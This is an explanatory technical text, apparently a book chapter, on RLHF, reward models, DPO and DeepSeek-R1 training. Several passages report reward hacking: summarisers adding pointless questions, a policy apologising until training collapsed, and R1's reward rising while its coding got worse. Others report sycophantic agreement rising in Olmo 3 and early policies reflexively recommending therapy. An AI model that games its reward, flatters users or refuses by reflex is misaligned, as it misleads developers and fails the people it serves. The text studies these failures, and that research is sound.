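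Some of the habits look like exaggerations of real patterns. The final reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model gave the new version the higher score less than two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time. On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, adding a pointless "What should I do?" to a summary raised the 1.3B model's score in about 66% of cases. Most posts in the dataset come from forums where people do ask for advice, so a closing question was probably correlated with good summaries there. A policy that maximises the score can end up adding such a question to every summary.

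The team's next batch of comparisons filled part of the gap. Of the 17,564 comparisons it added for the fourth reward model, 69% included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and nearly half showed two summaries from the same policy, at either 9.4 or 19.0 nats. The team then trained the final 1.3B policy against the new reward model, and it finished at 18.0 nats. By then, people had judged thousands of summaries at about that distance. Policies can move the same distance in different directions and produce different text, but the new reward model had far more relevant data.

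### What later experiments found

Human judgements are too expensive for measuring this effect in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from its choices, and policies trained against the proxies. All the policies started from supervised fine-tuning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that start, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

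$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants and the starting score is 0. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\ln d = a/b - 1$. The score is back to 0 at $\ln d = a/b$, where $d$ is $e$ times as large and the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. If the curve peaked at 30 nats, for example, the policy would be no better than the supervised model at about 220.

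Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, better data moved the peak in the policy's score, and more comparisons and larger reward models both reduced overoptimization. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same KL distance. Starting from a stronger supervised model therefore doesn't appear to cause overoptimization any sooner, though Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

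Gao and colleagues show that random errors in the reward model can't cause the decline by themselves if they are independent, well-behaved noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then wastes some effort but still raises the gold score. They attribute the decline mainly to policies producing text unlike the proxy's training data, which supports the same explanation for the Reddit summaries. Their experiment leaves out annotator errors, since it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

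In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the supervised model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings, so the disagreement remains open.

Their formula also predicts the gain from collecting new comparisons. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final score is $b\,d \ln k$ higher than with a single reward model. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same across stages and that the distances add up.

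Wolf and colleagues ran such stages in 2025, again with a gold model in place of people. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons, trained a reward model and trained a policy. In the first round, policies that went beyond about 200 nats collapsed to negative gold scores. By the fourth, scores stayed positive even at large distances, but gains had slowed after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds, as Stiennon and colleagues had done with their batches, worked best.

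The supervised model was useful in these later rounds too, since the most robust option was to discard the trained policy after each round and start again from the supervised model. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the flaws they had learned. Their outputs had also become less varied, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a better reward model. Restarting does limit how far training can go. These were small models with a simulated judge, so the size of the effects may not carry over to large systems.

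The problem still occurs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed. The paper feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model so that the reward model adapts as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates the reward model during training, using the policy's current answers. Such methods may keep a reward model up to date with the policy, but they can't supply people's opinion of a new kind of answer. A theoretical analysis, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), supports collecting more comparisons and using answers closer to those the trained policy will give.

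### The KL penalty and the Atari imitation loss

The KL penalty and the large-margin imitation loss that Ibarz and colleagues used on Atari both held the policy near demonstrated behaviour throughout training, but they act in different places.

The imitation loss applies only to situations in the recordings. If the agent enters a room the expert never entered, the loss doesn't specify what to do there, and the agent has to rely on whatever its network has generalised. The KL penalty, by contrast, applies to the policy's own output. The supervised model gives a probability for every possible next token after any text the policy has written, so the penalty still penalises departures from that model in unfamiliar text, although the model's probabilities may be a poor guide there.

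The Atari agent kept the recordings and continued to learn from them. Stiennon and colleagues' policy learned from the Reddit users' summaries only during supervised training, and its reinforcement learning used only the posts. The penalty preserved the supervised model's whole range of answers, including its mistakes.

A summary can be likely under the supervised model without being good. When annotators compared summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, they chose the one to which the model assigned higher probability 59% of the time. The same test on summaries from the 6.7B feedback model gave 48%, no better than chance. The penalty is useful because it roughly marks where the reward model can be trusted, but a policy trained only to minimize the penalty would never improve on the supervised model.

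Weakening either restraint helped at first in some cases. Enduro scores rose when the imitation loss faded, and the summaries improved when a lower $\beta$ let the policy move slightly away from the Reddit authors' habits. When training failed, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge stopped reliably doing what led to reward, whereas the summariser kept earning more reward for text that people liked less and less.

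## InstructGPT and Llama 2: whose answers people compared

The posts in the Reddit experiments came from a fixed dataset, so the supervised model influenced only the summaries. A general assistant has no fixed list of tasks, so its developers have to find out what people will ask it to do. OpenAI faced this problem when it trained GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, to follow written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the resulting models InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

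### Prompts from customers of the supervised model

About 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the SFT models were trained on these demonstrations. For the reward model, the contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, since the reward model scored the policy's answers.

At first OpenAI had few suitable prompts because customers seldom gave instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so the contractors wrote the first prompts too. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on uses people had described when joining the waiting list for OpenAI's models. OpenAI then trained an early InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and let customers try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. Those customers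 supplied most of the prompts for the reward model and all those for reinforcement learning, but contractors wrote most of the prompts for the demonstrations.

The reward model learns from prompts paired with answers, and the supervised stage affected both. People tend to ask a model for things it seems able to do. If the early version had written good stories but failed at arithmetic, users would probably have asked for more stories, leaving the reward model little arithmetic to learn from. In the reward model's actual data, 46% of customer prompts asked for free-form writing, 11% for brainstorming, and 3.5% for classification.

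The contractors' demonstrations were far more useful than their number suggests. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Against the SFT model, the FLAN version won 30% of comparisons and the T0 version 27%. The paper calls both "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which seems to understate the gap. The test prompts came from customers, who had written only about 1,400 of the demonstration prompts, so the SFT model had trained on few real requests.

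### Choosing the SFT model by its reward

The team trained its SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations. The models' loss on held-out demonstrations, the usual test for overfitting, began to rise after one pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The team therefore chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

The two measures can disagree because the loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the exact words a contractor wrote. A model can become overconfident about wording, which raises its loss, while the answers it writes keep getting better.

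Because the final SFT model was chosen by reward, the stages were less neatly ordered than the usual three-step diagram suggests. The reward model started as a copy of an SFT model with its output layer removed, so the one used for this choice had to be built from another supervised model. Through this choice, people's comparisons shaped the starting policy before reinforcement learning began.

The team also shifted the reward scores so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. A positive reward then meant that the reward model scored an answer above the average demonstration.

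### Mostly supervised answers

Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts could yield from about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. The same answer could appear in up to eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model trained on each answer up to eight times and overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this.

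Ouyang and colleagues write that the comparison and reinforcement stages can repeat indefinitely, with each new policy supplying answers for training the next reward model. In practice, they say, most of the comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from policies trained with PPO. The reward model was therefore trained mostly on answers like those of the starting policy, and less on answers like those it would score later. A per-token KL penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model, as it had with the Reddit summaries.

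### What each stage added

Contractors judged the models on prompts from customers whose data hadn't gone into training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to the SFT model of that size 73.4% of the time. (These InstructGPT models also trained on some ordinary pretraining text during PPO, to protect their results on academic tests. This made little difference to people's preferences.)

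The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough way to divide the credit. It turns each win rate into a difference between two scores, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.7, \qquad \ln\frac{0.734}{0.266} \approx 1.0$$

InstructGPT is 1.7 points above GPT-3 and 1.0 above the SFT model, so the SFT model is 0.7 above GPT-3. On this estimate, about two fifths of the improvement came from demonstrations and the rest from preference training. The SFT model would beat GPT-3 about two thirds of the time.

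The calculation assumes that preferences fit a single scale, and another of the paper's results is a reason for caution. GPT-3 improves a great deal if the prompt begins with a few examples of instructions and good answers. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such opening. With the best one they found, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time. The SFT model lost about as often, so by the same arithmetic an hour of prompt-writing improved GPT-3 about as much as training on 13,000 demonstrations. But the error margins are wide enough to hide a real difference, and the SFT model does better than the prompted GPT-3 when the paper compares both against a common baseline.

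None of the models in the evaluation was trained with PPO directly from GPT-3. The results show how much better the SFT model was than GPT-3, and how much PPO then improved it, but not how much worse the final model would have been without demonstrations. A weaker starting policy would also have changed the prompts and answers used to train the reward model.

The contractors who did most of the judging had also supplied the training data. Contractors who had supplied none of it had similar preferences, so the models hadn't simply learned one team's tastes. OpenAI also tested prompts that customers had written for ordinary GPT-3, in case the InstructGPT prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and the results changed little.

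### Llama 2 and the case for fewer demonstrations

Meta began the supervised training of its Llama 2 chat models with public instruction data, but found that much of the available data lacked variety and quality. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that results improved notably when the team set aside millions of these examples and used a smaller number written by paid annotators, who composed both the prompt and the answer. The team found that tens of thousands of annotator-written examples were enough, and stopped at 27,540.

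That is few compared with millions, but it's about twice the number of prompts in InstructGPT's demonstrations. The paper claims an improvement but gives no scores with that claim, so the size of the benefit is unclear. It also reports that data from different annotation companies produced markedly different models, which supports the point that it matters who writes the examples.

To decide whether to buy more handwritten answers, the team compared 180 of them with answers from the SFT model. The model's answers were often just as good, so annotators had little left to teach it by example. But people can judge work they couldn't produce, as the backflip had shown, so Meta moved its annotation budget to comparisons. The check was small and the team did the judging itself, but an earlier study had found something similar. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning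 from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that crowdworkers preferred its best model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time.

### New comparisons every week

Meta's annotators wrote prompts and, for each one, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures to make the answers more varied. The 1,418,091 comparisons came from conversations that averaged almost four turns. The annotators chose the topics, but in later turns the text before each answer also included the model's earlier answers.

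Meta's team collected comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train better reward models and then better policies. Before each round of tuning, it gathered new comparisons of the latest policies' answers. The team also used public comparison datasets to get the reward models started, and kept this data in the training set afterwards because it did no apparent harm and might make reward hacking harder.

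This process produced five successive versions of the chat model. The first four used rejection sampling, in which the largest model generates many answers to a prompt and the policy trains on the highest-scoring one as if it were a demonstration. Drawing more samples makes a good answer more likely. The fifth version added PPO after rejection sampling.

The team also found that it could replace too much of its old data. Version 3 trained only on answers from version 2 and became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by adding the best answers from all the earlier versions back into the training data.

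Llama 2 justifies collecting fresh comparisons by saying that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers from a policy it hasn't seen. The paper cites 2020 work by Scialom and colleagues for this and gives no measurement of its own alongside the claim, but one of its results fits. The public reward model from the Open Assistant project picked the preferred answer 53.8% of the time on Meta's helpfulness comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 67.7% of the time on comparisons collected by Anthropic. Meta's own helpfulness model scored 63.2% on the Meta data. But the two reward models also differed in size and learned from different annotators, so unfamiliar answers can't explain the whole gap.

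Accuracy on newer answers can also fall simply because better answers are harder to tell apart, as the Reddit summaries had shown. Meta's helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of its helpfulness pairs when the annotator called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% when the difference was negligible.

### A prompt in place of demonstrations

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, provide better evidence for collecting fresh comparisons, and they did so without a stage of supervised training on demonstrations. They started with a language model of 52 billion parameters and a prompt of example conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. They then used context distillation to train the model to behave without the prompt much as it would with it. The example conversations are demonstrations of a sort, but the researchers describe the procedure as closer to simple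 prompting than to supervised training. InstructGPT's results suggest that a good prompt can improve a model's answers considerably.

Crowdworkers chatted with the models and saw two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they picked the more helpful reply and the chat continued from it. The helpfulness data came in three parts:

- 44,000 comparisons of replies from the distilled model.
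- 52,000 comparisons of replies from the same model after selection. It usually wrote 16 replies, and an early reward model picked the best.
- 22,000 comparisons of replies from models trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced about once a week for five weeks.

The starting policy therefore generated most of the replies in about 81% of the helpfulness comparisons, even though the project is known for its "online" training. Even without a new policy, selecting among replies gave crowdworkers better ones to judge.

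Bai and colleagues tested whether comparisons of newer models' replies help by training two policies on the same number of helpfulness comparisons. One policy's reward model learned from 44,000 comparisons of the distilled model's replies. The other's learned from about 15,000 comparisons each of the distilled model's replies, selected replies, and replies from reinforcement-trained models. All other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the gain didn't come from having more data. Both the selected and the reinforcement-trained replies may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The researchers also suspect that their crowdworkers got better during the project, which would have favoured the later data.

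Their final reward model picked the preferred reply 74% of the time on the first kind of comparison, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. It had been trained on all three kinds, so accuracy probably fell because the paired replies were closer in quality rather than because they were unfamiliar.

A reward model trained only on model-written replies also misjudged some human writing. In one test, it scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections well above an honest reply that the assistant didn't know, both written by researchers. Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have failed because its training data contained nothing like such polished falsehoods. Stiennon and colleagues had included human summaries in many of their comparisons, which exposes a reward model to text that no policy produced.

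The table compares the three projects.

| | InstructGPT | Llama 2 | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | SFT on about 13,000 prompts | SFT on 27,540 examples | Distilled from a prompt |
| Who wrote the prompts that people judged | Mostly customers using an earlier SFT model | Annotators | Crowdworkers |
| Who wrote the answers | Mostly supervised policies | Successive chat models | Mostly the starting policy, often after selection |
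| Amount of comparison data | 33,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | 1.4 million pairs | About 162,000 pairs, including 44,000 on harmful requests |

InstructGPT relied more on the supervised model to keep the policy where its reward model was reliable, while Llama 2 collected new comparisons of the policy's answers as the policy changed. Bai and colleagues used a very small KL penalty, which they thought might be unnecessary. Their coefficient was 0.001 and the distance usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison.

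Their comparisons on harmful requests contained few good answers, because the team asked crowdworkers to provoke the models and choose the more harmful of two replies. Each conversation therefore got worse as it went on. The reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Early policies scored well by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team partly corrected this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future. Demonstrations of thoughtful refusals might also have helped by making such replies more common in the comparisons.

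### Where preference pairs come from now

Recent open models often train on preferences without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rearranging that formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

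The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\rho$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

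where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. At the start the two policies are identical, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626.

When DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, the policy generates no responses during training, so it can't explore and gets feedback only on the behaviour in the pairs. Whoever generates the pairs therefore shapes which behaviour is tried and which responses people compare, as the starting policy did in earlier systems.

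The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, has twice changed whose answers it compares. For each prompt in *Tulu 3* (2024), four models from a varied pool wrote answers and GPT-4o graded them. The team also made 19,444 pairs in which one answer came from its own SFT model and the other from a different model. These pairs made up 7% of the final mix for the smaller of its two models. Adding such pairs gave better results than using other models' answers alone.

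*Olmo 3* (2025) took the preferred and rejected answers for its reasoning models entirely from other models. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the two answers, because the team assumed the larger model's would usually be better. This approach, called delta learning, relies more on the contrast between the answers than on the quality of either.

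The team tested it on an SFT model that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Further supervised training on the preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with the weak ones raised it to 72.9. The SFT model had apparently learned all it could from imitating answers of that quality, but it could still learn from comparing them with weaker ones.

For its non-reasoning models, the team also tried the Tülu approach with answers from newer, stronger models, but this did no better than its old data, probably because the answers had become too similar in quality. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4, and combining these pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4. With the Reddit summaries, two competent answers let people judge finer points, but DPO seems to have needed bad answers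 as well.

A wide contrast also teaches unintended traits, because DPO favours whatever distinguishes the stronger model's answers from the weaker model's, including differences unrelated to quality. Larger models write longer answers, so the pairs favoured longer answers, and the Olmo team had to limit the difference to 100 tokens in its chat data. More worryingly, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with users to please them, more than doubled during DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. Training only on delta-learning pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

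Using more than one pair of models might dilute such quirks. In one set of tests in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), answers from a typical single pair raised average benchmark scores by 0.55%, and answers from multiple pairs raised them by 1.45%. Both gains are small, and the benchmarks measure ability rather than sycophancy.

Other projects still compare answers from the model they are training. *OffSeeker* (2026), a system for online research, does this much as InstructGPT did. Its SFT model attempts each task several times, and the two best and two worst attempts form up to four pairs, for about 21,000 pairs in total. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that projects usually do this because a policy trained only on other models' answers gets no feedback on text like its own. The paper questions whether a policy's own answers are always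 the better choice.

Renewing the pairs throughout training takes the most work, because a person or model has to judge each new batch. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which the current policy writes a large batch of answers before training starts or resumes, and the developers mix these with older data. If human judgement is the main cost, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) recommends generating many answers and asking people to compare only the most informative pairs. It reports that, with the same number of labels, this gives better results than common ways of choosing pairs.

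*Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses an automatic judge to evaluate answers the model writes during DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model writes 12 answers to each prompt, about 2.9 million over the whole run, and a third of the computers assigned to the job are used only to judge them. The 70-billion-parameter model trains on a fixed set of pairs first, then writes eight answers per prompt to save computing time. Both models go through reinforcement learning before preference training, so the judged answers come from a policy that has already changed since supervised training.

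## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without the supervised stage

InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Anthropic's assistant learned from examples of good answers, or from a prompt containing some, before reinforcement learning began. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without this stage. DeepSeek took a pretrained language model and rewarded it for correct answers to maths, coding, science and logic questions.

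DeepSeek described the work in a 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, and that September *Nature* published a version by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The researchers left out supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit what the model explored. They also argued that human-written training answers often omit explicit reflection and checking, so a model that copies them gets little practice at either.

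### Rewards from rules

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, using questions whose answers a program could check. These included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems.

For maths, the model had to put its final answer in a box. Software compared the answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, software ran the model's code on a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its final answer in separate marked sections. The prompt specified this layout but not how to reason.

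These rules are reliable but narrow. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The accuracy reward also does not depend on the reasoning, so a blind guess on a four-option question receives it a quarter of the time.

Guo and colleagues decided against a learned reward model for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during long training, and because retraining one takes a lot of computing power. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, an outside researcher says that people's preferences about text are subjective, whereas maths and code problems have verifiable answers.

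### How GRPO compares answers

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its developers had proposed in 2024 as a simpler and cheaper alternative to PPO. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question in a large batch, 8,192 answers in all.
2. The rules score every answer.
3. The software compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. The result is the answer's advantage.
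4. The software splits the answers into 16 smaller batches and updates the policy once on each. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. Each update also applies a KL penalty.

If the $G$ answers to a question have rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

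If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward, excluding the layout reward, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing about accuracy from the group.

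The policy is then trained to maximise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Bigl( \min\bigl( w_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(w_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \bigr) - \beta D_i \Bigr)$$

Here $w_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. It starts at 1 and changes as the policy trains on the other batches. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good answer's probability beyond $1+\varepsilon$ times its original value. In the first reinforcement stage of R1, the later model that DeepSeek built on this work, $\varepsilon$ was 10, so the limit was eleven times the original value. The researchers found that a lower $\varepsilon$ kept the model from learning from many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

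The penalty for each answer compares the policy $\pi$ with the reference policy $\rho$:

$$D_i = \frac{\rho(y_i \mid x)}{\pi(y_i \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\rho(y_i \mid x)}{\pi(y_i \mid x)} - 1$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model give the answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. For R1-Zero, the coefficient $\beta$ was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the latest policy became the new reference. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty could therefore slow the policy's movement without limiting its total distance from the pretrained model. The Reddit summariser's penalty was meant to keep the policy near text that its reward model could score accurately. A rule that checks a final answer doesn't need this restriction, because it works equally well on text from any policy.

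GRPO replaces PPO's value network with the average reward of the group. This avoids training a network, usually about as large as the policy, to score partly written answers, which is especially hard when the model may later reverse what it has written. The disadvantage is that every token in an answer gets the same credit, including mistakes in an answer that turns out to be correct.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, a common setting, and nearly as well with $\lambda$ at 1.0, in a test on maths problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. When $\lambda$ is 1, PPO's advantage is the actual outcome minus the value network's prediction, while lower values rely more on predictions made along the way (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). PPO therefore came closest to GRPO when it relied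 least on its value network.

### What changed during training

Guo and colleagues tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. The model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when they took the most common of several answers to each problem. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but went through ordinary supervised and reinforcement training, scored 39.2%.

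The policy also wrote much longer answers and more often used words associated with checking, such as "wait" and "mistake". *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a capability the model developed by itself. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But at about step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. Some of the late change may be due to the new limit.

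The starting scores help explain why the policy could learn without demonstrations. On a question that the policy answers correctly 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including a correct one. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is only 15%. The AIME average covers problems with very different success rates, but DeepSeek also measured accuracy by difficulty on MATH, another set of competition problems. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

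R1-Zero's results are strong evidence that a pretrained model can explore well enough to learn checkable tasks without demonstrations of those tasks. They don't show that human demonstrations would have made exploration worse, because DeepSeek didn't run the same reinforcement learning on a model first trained on human-written solutions. V3 isn't a fair comparison, since its later training differed in many other ways.

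R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. Its output was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the reasoning, and often ended with only the result. On IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, it scored 46.6, compared with 58.6 for the base model and 86.1 for V3. The rules rewarded correct answers in the right layout, so training did not encourage the model to write readably or keep to one language.

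### The cold-start examples

To fix these faults, DeepSeek built R1, first training the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which it called cold-start data. It did this mainly to make a better product, since users prefer reasoning that sounds natural and stays in the language of the question.

Most of the reasoning in these examples came from R1-Zero, which had learned through exploration without any demonstrations. The researchers sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more, using the annotators' versions as a guide, and people checked its output.

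The table gives figures from Guo and colleagues for R1 through its later stages. CNMO is a Chinese maths olympiad, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and Codeforces is a programming contest site. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model judges answers to general requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | After first RL stage | After second SFT stage | Final R1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
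| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

After the cold start, the model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but did worse at maths. Guo and colleagues call this a partial loss of reasoning ability and attribute it to the small number of examples. But this model was trained from V3-Base, so it never had R1-Zero's ability to begin with. Supervised training on a few thousand examples raised its AIME score from about 15.6% to 59.0%, roughly 70% of the gain R1-Zero made in 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero needed a great deal of exploration to find these solutions,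 but another copy of the base model could learn much of the skill by imitation.

R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. This fits the researchers' suspicion that human styles of reasoning limit a model, but R1-Zero was also allowed longer answers late in training, and R1 had an extra reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding scores and left maths scores about the same.

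### Where learned preferences came in

After the cold start, R1 was trained with reinforcement learning using the same kind of rules as R1-Zero, plus the language reward. DeepSeek then sampled many answers from the resulting policy and kept the correct, readable ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added about 200,000 others on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the second supervised stage started from V3-Base again, so what the earlier policy had learned carried over only through the answers it had generated.

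The final reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps and used learned preference rewards only in the last 400. The researchers trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers to general requests. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. The researchers kept only the pairs with a clear difference and made sure the preferred answers weren't longer overall than the rejected ones. They trained a second reward model on answers labelled safe or unsafe.

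In this last stage, R1's AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points and its Arena-Hard score by 17. The Arena-Hard gain calls for some caution because V3 had judged the training pairs using that benchmark's prompt format. But R1 also tied for first in January 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

The researchers kept this phase short because longer training on the helpfulness reward led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later edition covers R1, argues that preference rewards were feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. That is plausible, but this run shows that a model can still lose those skills if it trains against a learned reward for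 too long.

R1-Zero provides no evidence about the query distribution, because it used rules instead of a reward model and so needed no comparisons. R1 did use a reward model, but only after two supervised stages, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy that has only been pretrained is trained on learned preferences. GPT-2 was trained that way to write summaries in 2019, and it learned to copy from the source. Checking maths answers with a rule avoids the influence of annotators who prefer copied text, but that rule can't be used to reward good summaries.

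### Worked solutions in the pretraining data

One objection to calling this "pure" reinforcement learning is that the base model had already been trained on a huge number of worked solutions. DeepSeek largely accepts this, explaining in the preprint's appendix that V3-Base had seen a lot of maths and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning, so it could generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek used ordinary web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

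On this view, R1-Zero still had demonstrations, in its pretraining data. DeepSeek saved work by not needing new human solutions for the reinforcement learning tasks, but the model benefited from solutions that people had written for other reasons.

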